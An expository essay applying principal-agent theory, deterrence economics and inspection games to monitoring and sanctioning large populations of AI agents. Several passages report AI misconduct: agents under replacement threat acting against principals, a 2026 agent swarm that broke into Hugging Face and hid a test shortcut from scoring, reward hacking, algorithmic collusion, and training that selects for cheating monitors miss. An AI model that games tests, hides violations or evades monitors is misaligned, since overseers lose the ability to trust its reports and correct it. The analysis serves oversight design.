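# Enforcement, monitoring and incentive design for populations of AI agents

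## Principals, agents and the problem of governing many at once

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step instruction. Companies that build AI now run such agents in large numbers. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The count is Anthropic's own, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives it as "over 30,000" from the same company report. An agent population is a set of many AI agents that share an environment, resources or rules, and its members are often copies of a single model. Someone has to decide what the members may do, how to watch them and what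 happens when one breaks a rule.

Employers, insurers and regulators have long faced similar decisions about people, and economists have developed theories about those decisions. The theory of the principal-agent problem explains what goes wrong when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. Mechanism design is the study of rules that might fix these problems. The vocabulary applies easily to software, but whether the results also apply depends on facts about AI agents that researchers have only begun to establish.

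### Delegation and what the principal cannot see

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a mine owner who hires a miner and cannot watch him dig. Hard work costs the miner the equivalent of $10, and idling costs him nothing. The mine yields gold worth either $2,000 or $500. The chance of the larger find is two in three if the miner works hard and one in three if he idles. On a fixed wage he idles, because he gains nothing from effort, and the owner can expect $1,000 before wages.

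Suppose the owner instead pays a bonus, w, only for the larger find. The miner now earns (2/3)w − 10 on average if he works hard and (1/3)w if he idles, so he works hard once w reaches $30. The owner's expected income rises to $1,500, less an expected $20 in bonus. (Rauba and colleagues put the threshold at $100, which does not follow from their effort cost of $10, but the error does not change the lesson.) If the owner could see the miner's effort, she could pay him just $10 for it. The extra $10 he keeps on average is an agency rent, a gain beyond his next-best option (here, nothing) that he receives because the owner cannot monitor him perfectly.

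The miner's effort is a hidden action, something an agent does that its principal cannot see. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. Hidden information is a separate problem that exists before any work begins, when the agent knows something about itself or what it offers that the principal does not. The standard example is the used car market. Suppose half the cars for sale are sound and worth $10,000 to a buyer, while the other half are defective and worth $4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer at most the average, $7,000. Owners who value their sound cars at $8,000 then keep them, so only defective cars remain for sale and offers fall to $4,000. Economists call this adverse selection. A bonus for results does nothing to prevent it, but a warranty might, since offering one costs little only for the seller of a sound car.

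Both difficulties arise when AI agents delegate to one another. Often a supervising agent splits a job into parts, hands each part to a specialised agent and combines the results. If one of these agents is assigned to check 400 files for security flaws and reports only that it found none, the supervisor cannot tell whether it opened all of them, which is hidden action. The supervisor also cannot tell whether the underlying model is able to recognise such flaws, or what its training has disposed it to pursue, and these are hidden information. Rauba and colleagues trace the gap partly to the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. What the specialised agent reads stays in its own window unless something passes it to the supervisor. The supervisor is both a principal to the specialised agents and an agent of a person, who sees even less than it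 does.

Missing information does no harm by itself. If the agents' aims matched the principal's, the one-line report would be honest and the supervisor could rely on it. Rauba and colleagues therefore require a second condition, conflicting goals, and they cite tests in which models under threat of replacement acted against the people they worked for. Those tests were simulated, so they show that such conduct is possible but not how often it occurs in ordinary work. Goals can also conflict in less dramatic ways, as when an agent whose training rewarded quick completion has a reason, of a sort, to skip files.

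Rauba and colleagues also treat the agents' intermediate steps as largely hidden from the principal. This part of their case looks weaker, because an operator can record every command an agent issues, which no mine owner could do with a miner. Such a record would show whether the agent opened the 400 files, but it would be much less useful for judging whether the agent could have spotted the flaw.

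### Choosing rules so that self-interest gives the wanted result

A mechanism is a set of rules that fixes what agents may report or do and what follows from each choice. Its designer can change the rules but not the agents' private knowledge or interests. In Rauba and colleagues' notation, a mechanism has a decision rule, x, which selects an outcome, and a transfer rule, m, which assigns rewards and penalties. Agent i's payoff is u(x, θ) + m, where θ is its type, meaning everything private about the agent that matters to the rules, including its preferences, abilities and beliefs. The designer cannot see θ and has to choose x and m so that the agents' best choices produce the outcome the designer wants, whatever their types.

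A mechanism is incentive compatible when each agent does best by reporting truthfully and doing what the principal asks. An example shows why both conditions are needed. A company's coding agent must fix a bug, and only the agent learns whether the bug is small and needs a patch, or large and needs a rewrite. Doing a patch lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point, and doing a rewrite lowers it by 4. The company at first relies on the agent's report, awarding 10 points for a bug reported as small and 14 for one reported as large. An agent that honestly reports a small bug and patches it gains 9 points. If it reports a large bug but still applies only the patch, it gains 13. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, call this combination of a false report and disobedience a double deviation. A mechanism has to deter the combination as well as each part.

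The company can repair the scheme by giving 10 points for a reported small bug if the fix passes the tests, and 12 for a reported large bug if the fix passes and the platform's own record shows a rewrite. If the bug is small, an agent that reports it honestly and patches it nets 9 points. An agent that falsely reports it as large nets 8 if it does a needless rewrite and loses 1 if it patches. If the bug is large, a patch always fails the tests. An agent that reports the bug honestly and rewrites the code nets 8, while one that calls the bug small and rewrites the code nets 6. In both cases, the agent earns the most by reporting honestly and obeying. The repair required both new point values and a record that the agent could not write itself. Without that record, as long as a patch could pass the tests, no point values would have made a rewrite worth doing for an agent that could just claim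 to have done it.

Bergemann and colleagues allow rewards to be graded, as when developers reinforce wanted behaviour during training, or all-or-nothing, as when a user grants or denies an agent access to part of a computer. A permission system is a mechanism in this sense, even if the people who set it up didn't think of it as one.

### Recorded, monitored and verifiable

Suppose a company's log contains the entry "14:02, agent 4127 opened the file of customer passwords". The entry is recorded because the platform stored it and somebody could look it up. It is monitored only if a person or a program examines it. It is verifiable if the company could use it to prove to a third party, such as a court or an auditor, what agent 4127 did. Observability is a broader term for how much one can learn about an agent's behaviour from the available records and signals. An operator can have high observability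 and still learn very little if nobody examines those records and signals.

The gap between recording and monitoring has practical consequences. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, its newer monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point of the breach.

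Monitoring comes in degrees. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every agent action on Anthropic's platform before execution. In August it analysed more than 1 billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000. A separate system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. If the password entry were in one of the flagged transcripts, a program would almost certainly have processed it without any person reading it.

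An action is verifiable only if it can be proved to an outsider. A foreman may see a miner asleep and still be unable to prove it to an arbitrator. For the log entry, the company would have to show that agent 4127 opened the file, rather than another process using the same credentials, that nobody altered the entry afterwards, and that a rule in force at 14:02 forbade the action. Even then, the entry would not show why the agent opened the file, which a legitimate repair might have required. How much of this matters depends on the sanction the company wants to impose. It can suspend its own agent without an outsider's agreement, but it needs that agreement to recover damages from the firm that supplied the agent.

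Bergemann and colleagues base their theory on a useful kind of evidence, certificates that an agent can withhold but cannot forge. A log that the platform writes and the agent cannot edit comes close to this kind of evidence for the agent's actions. The agent's own account of why it opened a file does not qualify. Rauba and colleagues point out that a model's explanation of a decision is typically composed after the fact, and the supervisor usually has no access to the reasoning behind the decision.

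### What it means for an AI agent to have preferences

All of this theory assumes that agents prefer some results to others. That assumption needs defending when the agent is software rather than a miner, and Bergemann and colleagues offer two readings of it. On the literal reading, an AI agent's preferences are its rewards, the numerical scores that training pushes the system to increase. But developers first train a modern language model to predict the next word in a text and then modify it in complicated ways, so no single score describes what it ends up favouring.

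*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment with a simpler system that illustrates the difficulty. Researchers trained an agent on a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later placed the coin at random, the agent steered skilfully past the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had been rewarded for collecting coins, but it behaved as if it preferred going right. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the problem to an incomplete contract, because a designer cannot specify a reward for every circumstance, just as two firms cannot write a contract that covers every contingency.

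The other reading treats "preferences" as shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are stable and consistent, an observer can describe them as if the system were maximising some quantity, without settling what goes on inside it. Economists have long treated people this way. Bergemann and colleagues remark that an auctioneer can raise revenue without satisfactorily understanding how the human brain produces choice. On this reading, the CoinRun agent did prefer going right, and a designer who wants to predict its behaviour should work from that preference and ignore the coin. The preferences of a language-model agent also depend on its instructions, so an agent told to make a million dollars will choose differently from the same model told to tidy a database.

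Even the shorthand may attribute too much to software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) warns that words such as "agency" can misleadingly anthropomorphise AI systems and obscure the human and organisational setting in which they operate. It uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a person in the loop, not independent will. In practice, talk of what agent 4127 "wanted" with the password file can distract from the engineer who gave it access.

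The shorthand makes no claim about an inner life, so this objection does not defeat it. But it is useful only to the extent that the behaviour it summarises is consistent, and the evidence for that is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose much as expected utility theory predicts, and others that cast doubt on whether the models have stable preferences. In one set of tests on strategic reasoning, the best model of 2024 scored only 33 per cent better than guessing, though that model is long superseded. Pierucci and colleagues cite work in which larger models had more coherent preferences, which would suggest that consistency is becoming safer to assume. Hadfield and Koh still decline to treat AI agents as if they were simply humans, and that seems right. An operator who relies on a reward or a penalty assumes that the agent's choices respond to it in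 a regular way, and can test that assumption in the setting at hand first.

### What changes when there are many

Solving the problem for one agent does not solve it for a thousand. One reason is that the agents share resources. Suppose 100 agents share a cluster of machines for testing code. An agent that submits ten unnecessary test runs gets all the benefit of the extra checking but, on average, only a hundredth of the delay. The cluster may slow almost to a stop even though every agent is doing its assigned task well.

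Agents can also produce results together that are not visible in any single agent's conduct. Hadfield and Koh describe pricing programs that learned in repeated simulated markets to hold prices above the competitive level, without any instruction to collude. They also cite evidence of a similar effect after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017. Collusion here means coordination among agents at the principal's expense. Pierucci and colleagues argue that auditing agents one at a time will miss it, since each agent may be pursuing its assigned goal faithfully. They propose rules for the whole system that set who may act, what overseers can observe, which actions are penalized, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. It is much less clear how often well-behaved agents drift into collusion outside simulated markets.

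People in a human workforce make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out. Errors by copies of one AI model may not be independent in this way. Hadfield and Koh show why this matters when AI agents buy on people's behalf: the agents' errors would leave market prices undistorted if the market is large and the errors average zero and are independent of one another. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of misreading a certain instruction. If their errors are independent, about 10 agents will misread it, and a total above 25 is very unlikely. If they all err together, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them misreads it and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 10 in both cases, but a safeguard built to handle 10 failures would be useless against 1,000.

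Similarity may also help agents coordinate. Hadfield and Koh discuss programs that can read one another's source code and choose their moves based on it. In theory, such programs can cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player ordinarily does better by betraying the other. This is welcome to a principal who wants the agents to work together, but much less welcome to one who uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work.

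Finally, agents produce more activity than people can read. Anthropic's monitor analysed a billion or more decisions in August. Reading them at one second each would take about 278,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for roughly 1,700 people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their own agents produced. Employees have turned instead to what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes building tools that make the agents' activity visible and overseeing the pipelines in which the agents run.

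## How detection and penalties deter, and when they are overwhelmed

No one can check everything a large population of agents produces, so a principal has to influence how agents behave in unchecked work. Deterrence can do this if each agent expects to lose more from a violation than it gains. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gave this idea its standard economic form. Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time in any other way. He argued that offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

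The expected penalty for breaking a rule is ps, the detection probability multiplied by the sanction. The sanction, s, is the loss that a principal imposes on an agent for a violation, such as suspension, lost permissions or fewer resources. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the principal finds a given violation and acts on it. If the agent gains g by violating, its expected net gain is g − ps, so it expects to lose by violating when ps is greater than g.

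Suppose a coding agent saves effort worth 1 point by skipping a required security check, and the sanction for skipping it is 5 points. If the probability of detection is 10 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.5 points and the agent gains by skipping the check. At 30 per cent, the expected penalty is 1.5 points and the agent does better by running it. The break-even probability is 20 per cent. This assumes that sanctions affect an AI system's choices.

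Becker looked for the values of p and s that minimise the total of the harm from offences, the expense of catching offenders and the burden of punishing them, even if some violations remain. A fine adds almost nothing to that total because someone else receives the money, whereas a prison term harms the prisoner and taxpayers pay for it. Suspending a useful agent is closer to prison in this respect, since the principal loses the agent's work.

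### Rare audits and heavy penalties

Becker's condition depends only on the product of p and s, which suggests that a company could save money by auditing fewer tasks and raising the penalty. If its agents complete 10,000 tasks a day and each audit costs $2, the company could audit 2,500 tasks and deduct 5 points for each violation it finds, or audit 100 tasks and deduct 125 points. The expected penalty for a violation is 1.25 points in both cases, but the first scheme costs $5,000 a day and the second costs $200. One audit a day with a penalty of 12,500 points would give the same expected penalty for $2.

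Becker showed that if offenders care only about average outcomes and not about risk, the cheapest policy is to push the detection probability towards zero and raise the penalty to compensate. He thought the savings might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely while catching few offenders. But he did not think the policy was right for the offenders he had data on, because studies of seven American felonies suggested that they responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his model that means they like risk, so a large but unlikely penalty deters them poorly.

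In *When Brute Force Fails*, a study of crime control, Mark Kleiman (2005) argued that a severe penalty has little effect on many offenders if it is unlikely and months away, because they are impulsive, short-sighted and badly informed. He concluded that quick, predictable punishments usually deter more than slow, random ones of the same total severity.

Heavy penalties would have other problems even if every agent calculated perfectly. One is that an offender can lose only what it has. If an agent would lose 40 points of future reward through permanent suspension, a nominal penalty of 12,500 points is really a penalty of 40. To deter a violation worth 1 point, the company then needs a detection probability above 2.5 per cent. A violation worth 10 points requires more than 25 per cent, so rare audits fail first against the most rewarding violations.

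Monitors also flag agents that have complied. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 tasks, of which 100 contain violations, and flags 90 per cent of the violations and 2 per cent of the compliant tasks. It will flag 90 violations and 198 compliant tasks, so more than two-thirds of the sanctions will fall on agents that did nothing wrong. This share rises as deterrence succeeds, because there are fewer violations to find. False accusations also weaken deterrence, which depends on how much more an agent can expect to lose by violating than by complying.

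When each mistaken penalty takes 125 points instead of 5 from an innocent agent, a careful company will investigate each case for longer, which uses up some of the money it saved on audits. Becker noted a related effect in courts, where judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. A heavier sanction, meant to make up for a lower probability of detection, can then lower that probability further.

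A maximum penalty for every offence also gives an agent no reason to stop at a small one. Suppose an agent can gain 12 points by opening a forbidden file and another 3 by copying it elsewhere. It has a 25 per cent chance of being caught, and the sanction for either act is the maximum of 40 points. The agent expects to lose 10 points whether or not it also copies the file, so it does both and nets 5. If the company lowers the sanction for opening the file to 20 points, opening it nets 7 points and doing both still nets 5, so the agent stops after opening it. Economists call this incentive to stop at the lesser offence marginal deterrence. The company could instead keep the maximum sanction and watch for copying more closely than for opening, if its monitoring can distinguish the two.

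### The inspection game

In Becker's model, the principal sets a detection probability and keeps to it. But if inspections use resources, an inspector may stop inspecting when there are few violations to find. The inspection game models this by having the agent and the inspector each choose without knowing what the other will do.

Suppose the agent gains 1 point by violating and loses 5 if the inspector looks. The inspector loses 1 point by looking and gains 10 by catching a violation.

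| | Inspector looks | Inspector does not look |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | Agent −4, inspector +9 | Agent +1, inspector 0 |
| Agent complies | Agent 0, inspector −1 | Agent 0, inspector 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the agent always complies, the inspector stops looking. The agent then starts to violate, the inspector starts looking again, and the agent goes back to complying. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing strategy.

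Let v be the probability that the agent violates and q the probability that the inspector looks. The inspector gains 10v − 1 on average by looking, which is zero when v is 10 per cent. The agent gains 1 − 5q on average by violating, which is zero when q is 20 per cent. In general, the break-even value of v is the cost of looking divided by the reward for a catch, and the break-even value of q is the agent's gain from an undetected violation divided by the sanction.

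The sanction appears only in the formula for q, the inspection rate. If the company doubles the sanction to 10 points, the inspector looks 10 per cent of the time instead of 20, and the agent still violates 10 per cent of the time. The heavier penalty would discourage the agent if inspections continued at the old rate. But looking would then no longer be worthwhile, so the inspector would cut back until violating was worth the risk again. Halving the cost of looking would halve the violation rate to 5 per cent.

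The political scientist George Tsebelis drew this conclusion in 1989, and *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (Spengler, 2012) contrasts it with Becker's. Several later models avoid the result by changing its assumptions. If the inspector keeps the fine, for example, a larger fine also increases the reward for inspecting. When the fine is the inspector's only reward, doubling it from 5 points to 10 cuts the violation rate from 20 per cent to 10.

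Simulations can also give results that differ from Tsebelis's. *Understanding the Interaction between Cyclists’ Traffic Violations and Enforcement Strategies* modelled cyclists and traffic police who adjusted their behaviour over time. As the fine rose through three levels, the violation rate fluctuated around 38, 30 and then 25 per cent, while the enforcement rate fell from about 83 to 63 to 50 per cent. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) added random fluctuations in the numbers of offenders and inspectors, which the equilibrium calculation leaves out, and found that high penalties suppressed crime very effectively. These findings come from models, not observations, but they suggest that Tsebelis's result is fragile.

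Spengler's own game is about bribery, which needs both a briber and an official who returns the favour. Heavier penalties on the official reduce completed bribery, but heavier penalties on the briber increase it. The inspection rate has to stay at the level that leaves the official indifferent between returning the favour and not, so only more frequent favours from the official can offset the briber's heavier penalty. The situation is similar when one AI agent asks for access it should not have and another grants it. If Spengler's result carries over, the company should penalise the agent that grants the access.

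For an operator of AI agents, the most useful reply to Tsebelis may be to commit to a fixed audit rate. Suppose the company announces that its software will audit a random 21 per cent of tasks and lets no one lower the rate. The expected penalty for a violation is 1.05 points and the gain is 1, so the agent always complies. But the company has to keep paying for audits that find nothing, and after a year of clean results a manager will be tempted to cut them. That temptation, more than the size of the penalty, is the main problem in the inspection game.

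### When violations outrun enforcement

A company can also fail to enforce its rules because it lacks the capacity to follow up cases. Recording every action does not solve this, since logging violations deters nobody if no consequences follow. When violations increase and enforcement resources do not, each violator faces less risk of punishment, which encourages more violations. Kleiman calls this enforcement swamping.

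A hypothetical company has 1,000 agents, each of which can gain 1 point a day by violating a rule. The sanction is 5 points, and the company can follow up 50 cases a day, chosen at random from the violations in its log. If V agents violate the rule and V is greater than 50, each violator has a 50/V chance of punishment and an expected penalty of 250/V points.

| Agents violating | Detection probability | Expected penalty | Does violating pay? |
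|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 5.00 | No |
| 100 | 50% | 2.50 | No |
| 200 | 25% | 1.25 | No |
| 250 | 20% | 1.00 | Break-even |
| 400 | 12.5% | 0.63 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.25 | Yes |

The tipping point is 250 violators. Below it, the expected penalty exceeds the one-point gain from violating, so some violators stop, which raises the risk for those who continue. Above it, the gain exceeds the expected penalty, so more agents start to violate. The same agents under the same rules can therefore settle at nearly full compliance or almost none, depending on how many violate at the start.

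The company imposes no sanctions when everyone complies, but 50 a day when everyone violates, and those 50 deter nobody. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) conclude in *The dynamics of deterrence* that making punishment more likely can reduce the amount inflicted, provided that it tips the population from the high-violation state to the low one. An increase in enforcement that is too small to do this may lead to more punishment. If the company follows up 150 cases a day while all 1,000 agents violate, the expected penalty is still only 0.75 points, so the number of sanctions triples without changing anyone's behaviour.

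To restore compliance while treating every violator alike, the company would have to raise the sanction above 20 points or its capacity above 200 cases a day. The extra capacity could be temporary, since 50 cases a day are enough to maintain compliance once it is restored. Acting early requires much less extra capacity. With 260 violators, the company needs to handle just over 52 cases a day, only a few more than it already can. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, similarly conclude that enforcement against illegal markets does more good before the market has grown.

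Real agents would not all gain the same amount from a violation. Suppose their gains are spread evenly between 0 and 2 points, so the average is still 1. With capacity for 50 cases a day, the bad state now has about 854 violators, because the agents with the least to gain still comply. Raising capacity to 75 cases reduces the number to 750, and raising it to 99 reduces it to 550. Above 100 cases, the bad state disappears and violations fall to zero. Variation among agents therefore makes the change less abrupt but does not remove the tipping point. As capacity approaches 100 cases, each added case prevents more violations than the one before.

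Evidence from road policing suggests a different pattern, one of diminishing returns. *Effectiveness of roadside alcohol testing in reducing fatal accidents and fatal drinking-driving* cites Rune Elvik's argument that extra enforcement brings progressively smaller reductions in crashes. A city that follows this pattern is probably not close to a tipping point. A company should check which pattern its own agents follow before paying for a crackdown.

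### Concentrating enforcement

Suppose all 1,000 agents are violating and the company can pursue only 50 cases a day. If it spreads its effort evenly, each agent expects to lose 0.25 points and keeps violating. The company could instead announce that it will pursue violations by agents 1 to 200 first. Even if all 200 continue, each then has a 25 per cent chance of punishment and an expected penalty of 1.25 points, so each does better to comply.

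Once they do, the company can use its capacity of 50 cases a day on other agents. It adds agents 201 to 400 to the list, keeping the first 200 at the top in case any of them start violating again. It then adds the next 200, and the next. After four rounds, 800 agents comply and 200 violators remain. This is below the tipping point, so the last group has reason to comply without being put on the list. The company never has to handle more than 50 cases a day. Kleiman and Kilmer call this strategy dynamic concentration.

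Each group must have fewer than 250 members. Otherwise, if all its members violate, each one's risk of punishment will be too low to deter them, as it was in the whole population. Smaller groups make the threat clearer. With groups of 50, every violator in the targeted group is certain to lose 5 points, and Kleiman expects people to notice a move to certainty much sooner than a modest rise in risk. However, using smaller groups takes more rounds.

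*Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) illustrates why this works with a two-person example. Al and Bob can each comply with a rule at a cost of $10 or violate it and risk a $15 penalty, and the authority can punish only one of them. If both violate, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate. The authority then announces that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al complies because he is now certain to be punished if he violates. Bob is then the only possible violator, so he complies too, and the authority has deterred both without punishing anyone or paying for extra capacity.

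An agent cannot respond to a priority order that it doesn't know about. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review of policing programmes that use this approach, describes warning the chosen group directly and explicitly as a key element. The company must also be able to carry out its threats. Kleiman writes that a bluff may work once, but a threat that fails makes later ones less credible. He cites a Hawaiian probation programme and a crackdown on drug markets in High Point, North Carolina, as signs that concentrating enforcement is feasible. Neither shows how much the priority order contributed on its own.

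Kleiman also concedes that a compliant population will overwhelm the authority again if enough people violate on the same day. He thinks this is unlikely among commuters parking their cars, because they would have to hold a meeting or form a conspiracy. Copies of one AI model may violate together without any such planning. If a software update leads 300 agents to misread the same rule on the same morning, the expected penalty falls to 0.83 points and the other 700 have reason to join them. A permanent priority order would help, because the agents at the top of the list would still face certain punishment and the company could work its way down the list again.

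### Starting with light sanctions

Penalties can also be graduated, so that an agent's first or minor offence brings a light penalty and repeated or serious offences bring heavier ones. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found this pattern in communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed graduated sanctions among eight features that such long-lasting institutions tended to share. In some Japanese villages, for instance, the guards of the common land could demand cash or sake for a minor breach.

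Such penalties were often smaller than the gain from breaking the rule, so Becker's condition does not explain why people obeyed. Ostrom argued that most people are willing to comply as long as they believe others do too. A small penalty reminds the offender that somebody is watching and reassures everyone else that violations are noticed. A large fine might make someone who broke a rule in an emergency resentful and less willing to comply in future. Her evidence comes from comparing cases, and the successful communities shared several other features, so it cannot show how much the graduated sanctions contributed.

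A purely self-interested agent may also respond to inspection rates that depend on its record. Suppose a company inspects 5 per cent of tasks in a lightly watched group and 15 per cent in a closely watched one. An agent moves to the closely watched group when an inspection catches it violating, and moves back when an inspection there finds it complying. As before, a violation gains 1 point and the sanction is 5 points. Neither inspection rate would deter violations by itself, because the expected penalties of 0.25 and 0.75 points are smaller than the gain.

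Yet the agent does better to comply while the company is watching it closely. If it keeps violating, it stays under close watch and nets 0.25 points per task. If it complies, it gains nothing for an average of about seven tasks and then returns to the lightly watched group. There it can violate for about 20 tasks before an inspection catches it, which nets 15 points after the sanction. Over the whole cycle it averages about 0.56 points per task. The agent therefore complies about a quarter of the time, although the company inspects only 7.5 per cent of tasks overall. If the company used that rate for all tasks, the agent would never comply.

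This is a simplified version of a model that Harrington proposed in 1988 to explain why many firms obey regulations despite rare audits and low fines. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested it in a laboratory by moving participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted, which they attributed to participants' imperfect rationality.

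Experiments also suggest that light sanctions work best when cooperating costs little. *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* used the snowdrift game, in which two people both benefit if either clears the road, but each would prefer the other to do the work. When cooperating cost little, small fines changed people's behaviour about as well as large ones. When it cost a lot, the smaller fine led only 8 per cent of defectors to cooperate in the next round, and the larger fine only 11 per cent.

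Graduated sanctions answer some of the objections to maximum penalties. An agent that has committed a minor violation still has something to lose by going further, and a mistaken accusation does less damage if the first penalty is a warning. Graduated sanctions are unsuitable for violations that would do serious harm the first time, and the company would do better to withhold permission for those actions in advance. They also depend on a record that follows the offender, since an agent that can start each task under a new identity will always be on its first offence. *Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests rules that include both declared sanctions and a path back to good standing on agents in a simulated market.

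## What a penalty does to an AI agent

In the examples so far, a sanction has been a number of points. For a human employee, those points could stand for lost pay, a fine or a damaged career, but an AI agent has no wage, property or career. A company that wants to penalise one has to take away something else, and its choice determines who bears the loss and whether the agent's behaviour changes.

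### What an agent can lose

The most direct penalty is a lower reward in training. After a model attempts a task, developers adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to make high-scoring conduct more common and low-scoring conduct rarer. Developers give up nothing by deducting points for a violation, and Bergemann and colleagues treat such rewards as unlimited in size. This removes one difficulty with heavy penalties, which is that an offender can lose only what it has. But developers adjust the model only after the attempt that broke the rule is over, so the deduction changes how later copies behave and takes nothing from the copy that misbehaved.

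A penalty can remove permissions from an agent already at work, such as access to a customer database. This makes the agent less useful to its principal, but it makes the database safer even if the agent doesn't respond to incentives. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for knowledge bases that many agents edit, therefore uses sanctions for both deterrence and containment. It doesn't assume that all agents will respond to deterrence, or that none will.

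Computing power is closer to a currency. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that an AI system cannot run without it and needs it for almost any goal. A company that halves an agent's computing budget will get slower or worse work from that agent, though it can give the spare capacity to another agent.

A suspended AI agent stops running, but it doesn't lose pay each day as a suspended employee does. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests excluding repeat offenders for longer periods. A longer exclusion deters an agent more only if the agent's choices depend on the work it would miss, though its principal loses that work either way.

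Finally, a company can replace the agent. It can end one copy's run and start another from the same model at little cost, but the new copy will have the same dispositions. Retiring the whole model removes those dispositions, but it costs much more because the developer loses the money it spent on training.

An agent's owner can also pay directly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might cause. A person or company provides the money and so has a reason to supervise the agent more carefully.

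### Anticipating a penalty

A penalty can change behaviour in two ways. An agent may anticipate the penalty and avoid the conduct that triggers it. Training or replacement may also remove the conduct that monitors catch and keep the rest. This selection effect changes behaviour whether or not any agent foresees the penalty.

Deterrence theory assumes that an agent weighs the expected penalty against the gain from breaking a rule. An AI agent can do this without ever having been penalized, because its instructions can describe the rule and the penalty. But many agents begin each task with no memory of the last, and an earlier suspension cannot deter an agent that has no record of it. *Deliberative Curation* therefore proposes publishing the rules and each agent's sanction status, and making agents and their operators responsible for checking them.

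The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 spent five days trying to avoid a penalty that did not exist. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR who helped investigate the incident, describes it in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible. Within four hours of setting up a shared message board, they had a shortcut that would have produced the right answer to any task. They then looked for ways to hide what they had done because they expected the scoring program to fail them for using the shortcut, but OpenAI's version of the test did not check for it.

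The expected penalty thus led agents to hide violations instead of working honestly. Most agents on the message board had impossible tasks, so honest work would have earned them nothing. A penalty gives an agent a reason to comply only if complying leaves it better off than hiding the violation. Some agents also believed they would fail whatever they did, because they had already seen the shortcut answer, so they were willing to risk their own tasks in experiments that might help the others. Maximum penalties have the same weakness, because an agent that already expects the maximum has no further penalty to fear.

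Other evidence suggests that anticipation depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test model that the company deliberately trained in 80 simulated environments that allowed reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded. A penalty that works on a model during a graded test may therefore have little effect on the same model in ordinary work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on the reward it expects.

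People also obey rules out of conscience or to avoid disapproval. Pierucci and colleagues argue that AI agents may lack reliable equivalents of these motives, so compliance has to depend on the formal sanction alone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) is less sure, because language models learn from human writing and may respond when other agents refuse their requests or record disapproval. It concedes that nobody knows whether such signals change an agent's later behavior.

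### Selecting for what the monitor misses

The second route needs no foresight. Suppose a developer trains a coding model on 1,000 attempts at a task. The model works honestly in 900 attempts, and half of these pass the test. It cheats in the other 100, using a method the monitor always catches in 60 and one the monitor always misses in 40. Both methods pass the test. A pass earns 1 point, but the developer cuts the score to 0 when the monitor catches cheating. Training then makes each kind of behavior more or less common in proportion to its average score.

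In the first round, honest work earns 450 points, undetected cheating earns 40 and detected cheating earns none. Undetected cheating therefore supplies 40 of the 490 points, and its share of attempts rises from 4 to 8.2 per cent. The ratio of undetected cheating to honest work doubles in every later round.

| | Honest | Cheating the monitor catches | Cheating the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
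| At the start | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| After one round with the penalty | 91.8% | 0% | 8.2% |
| After five rounds with the penalty | 41.3% | 0% | 58.7% |
| After five rounds without the penalty | 22.0% | 46.8% | 31.2% |

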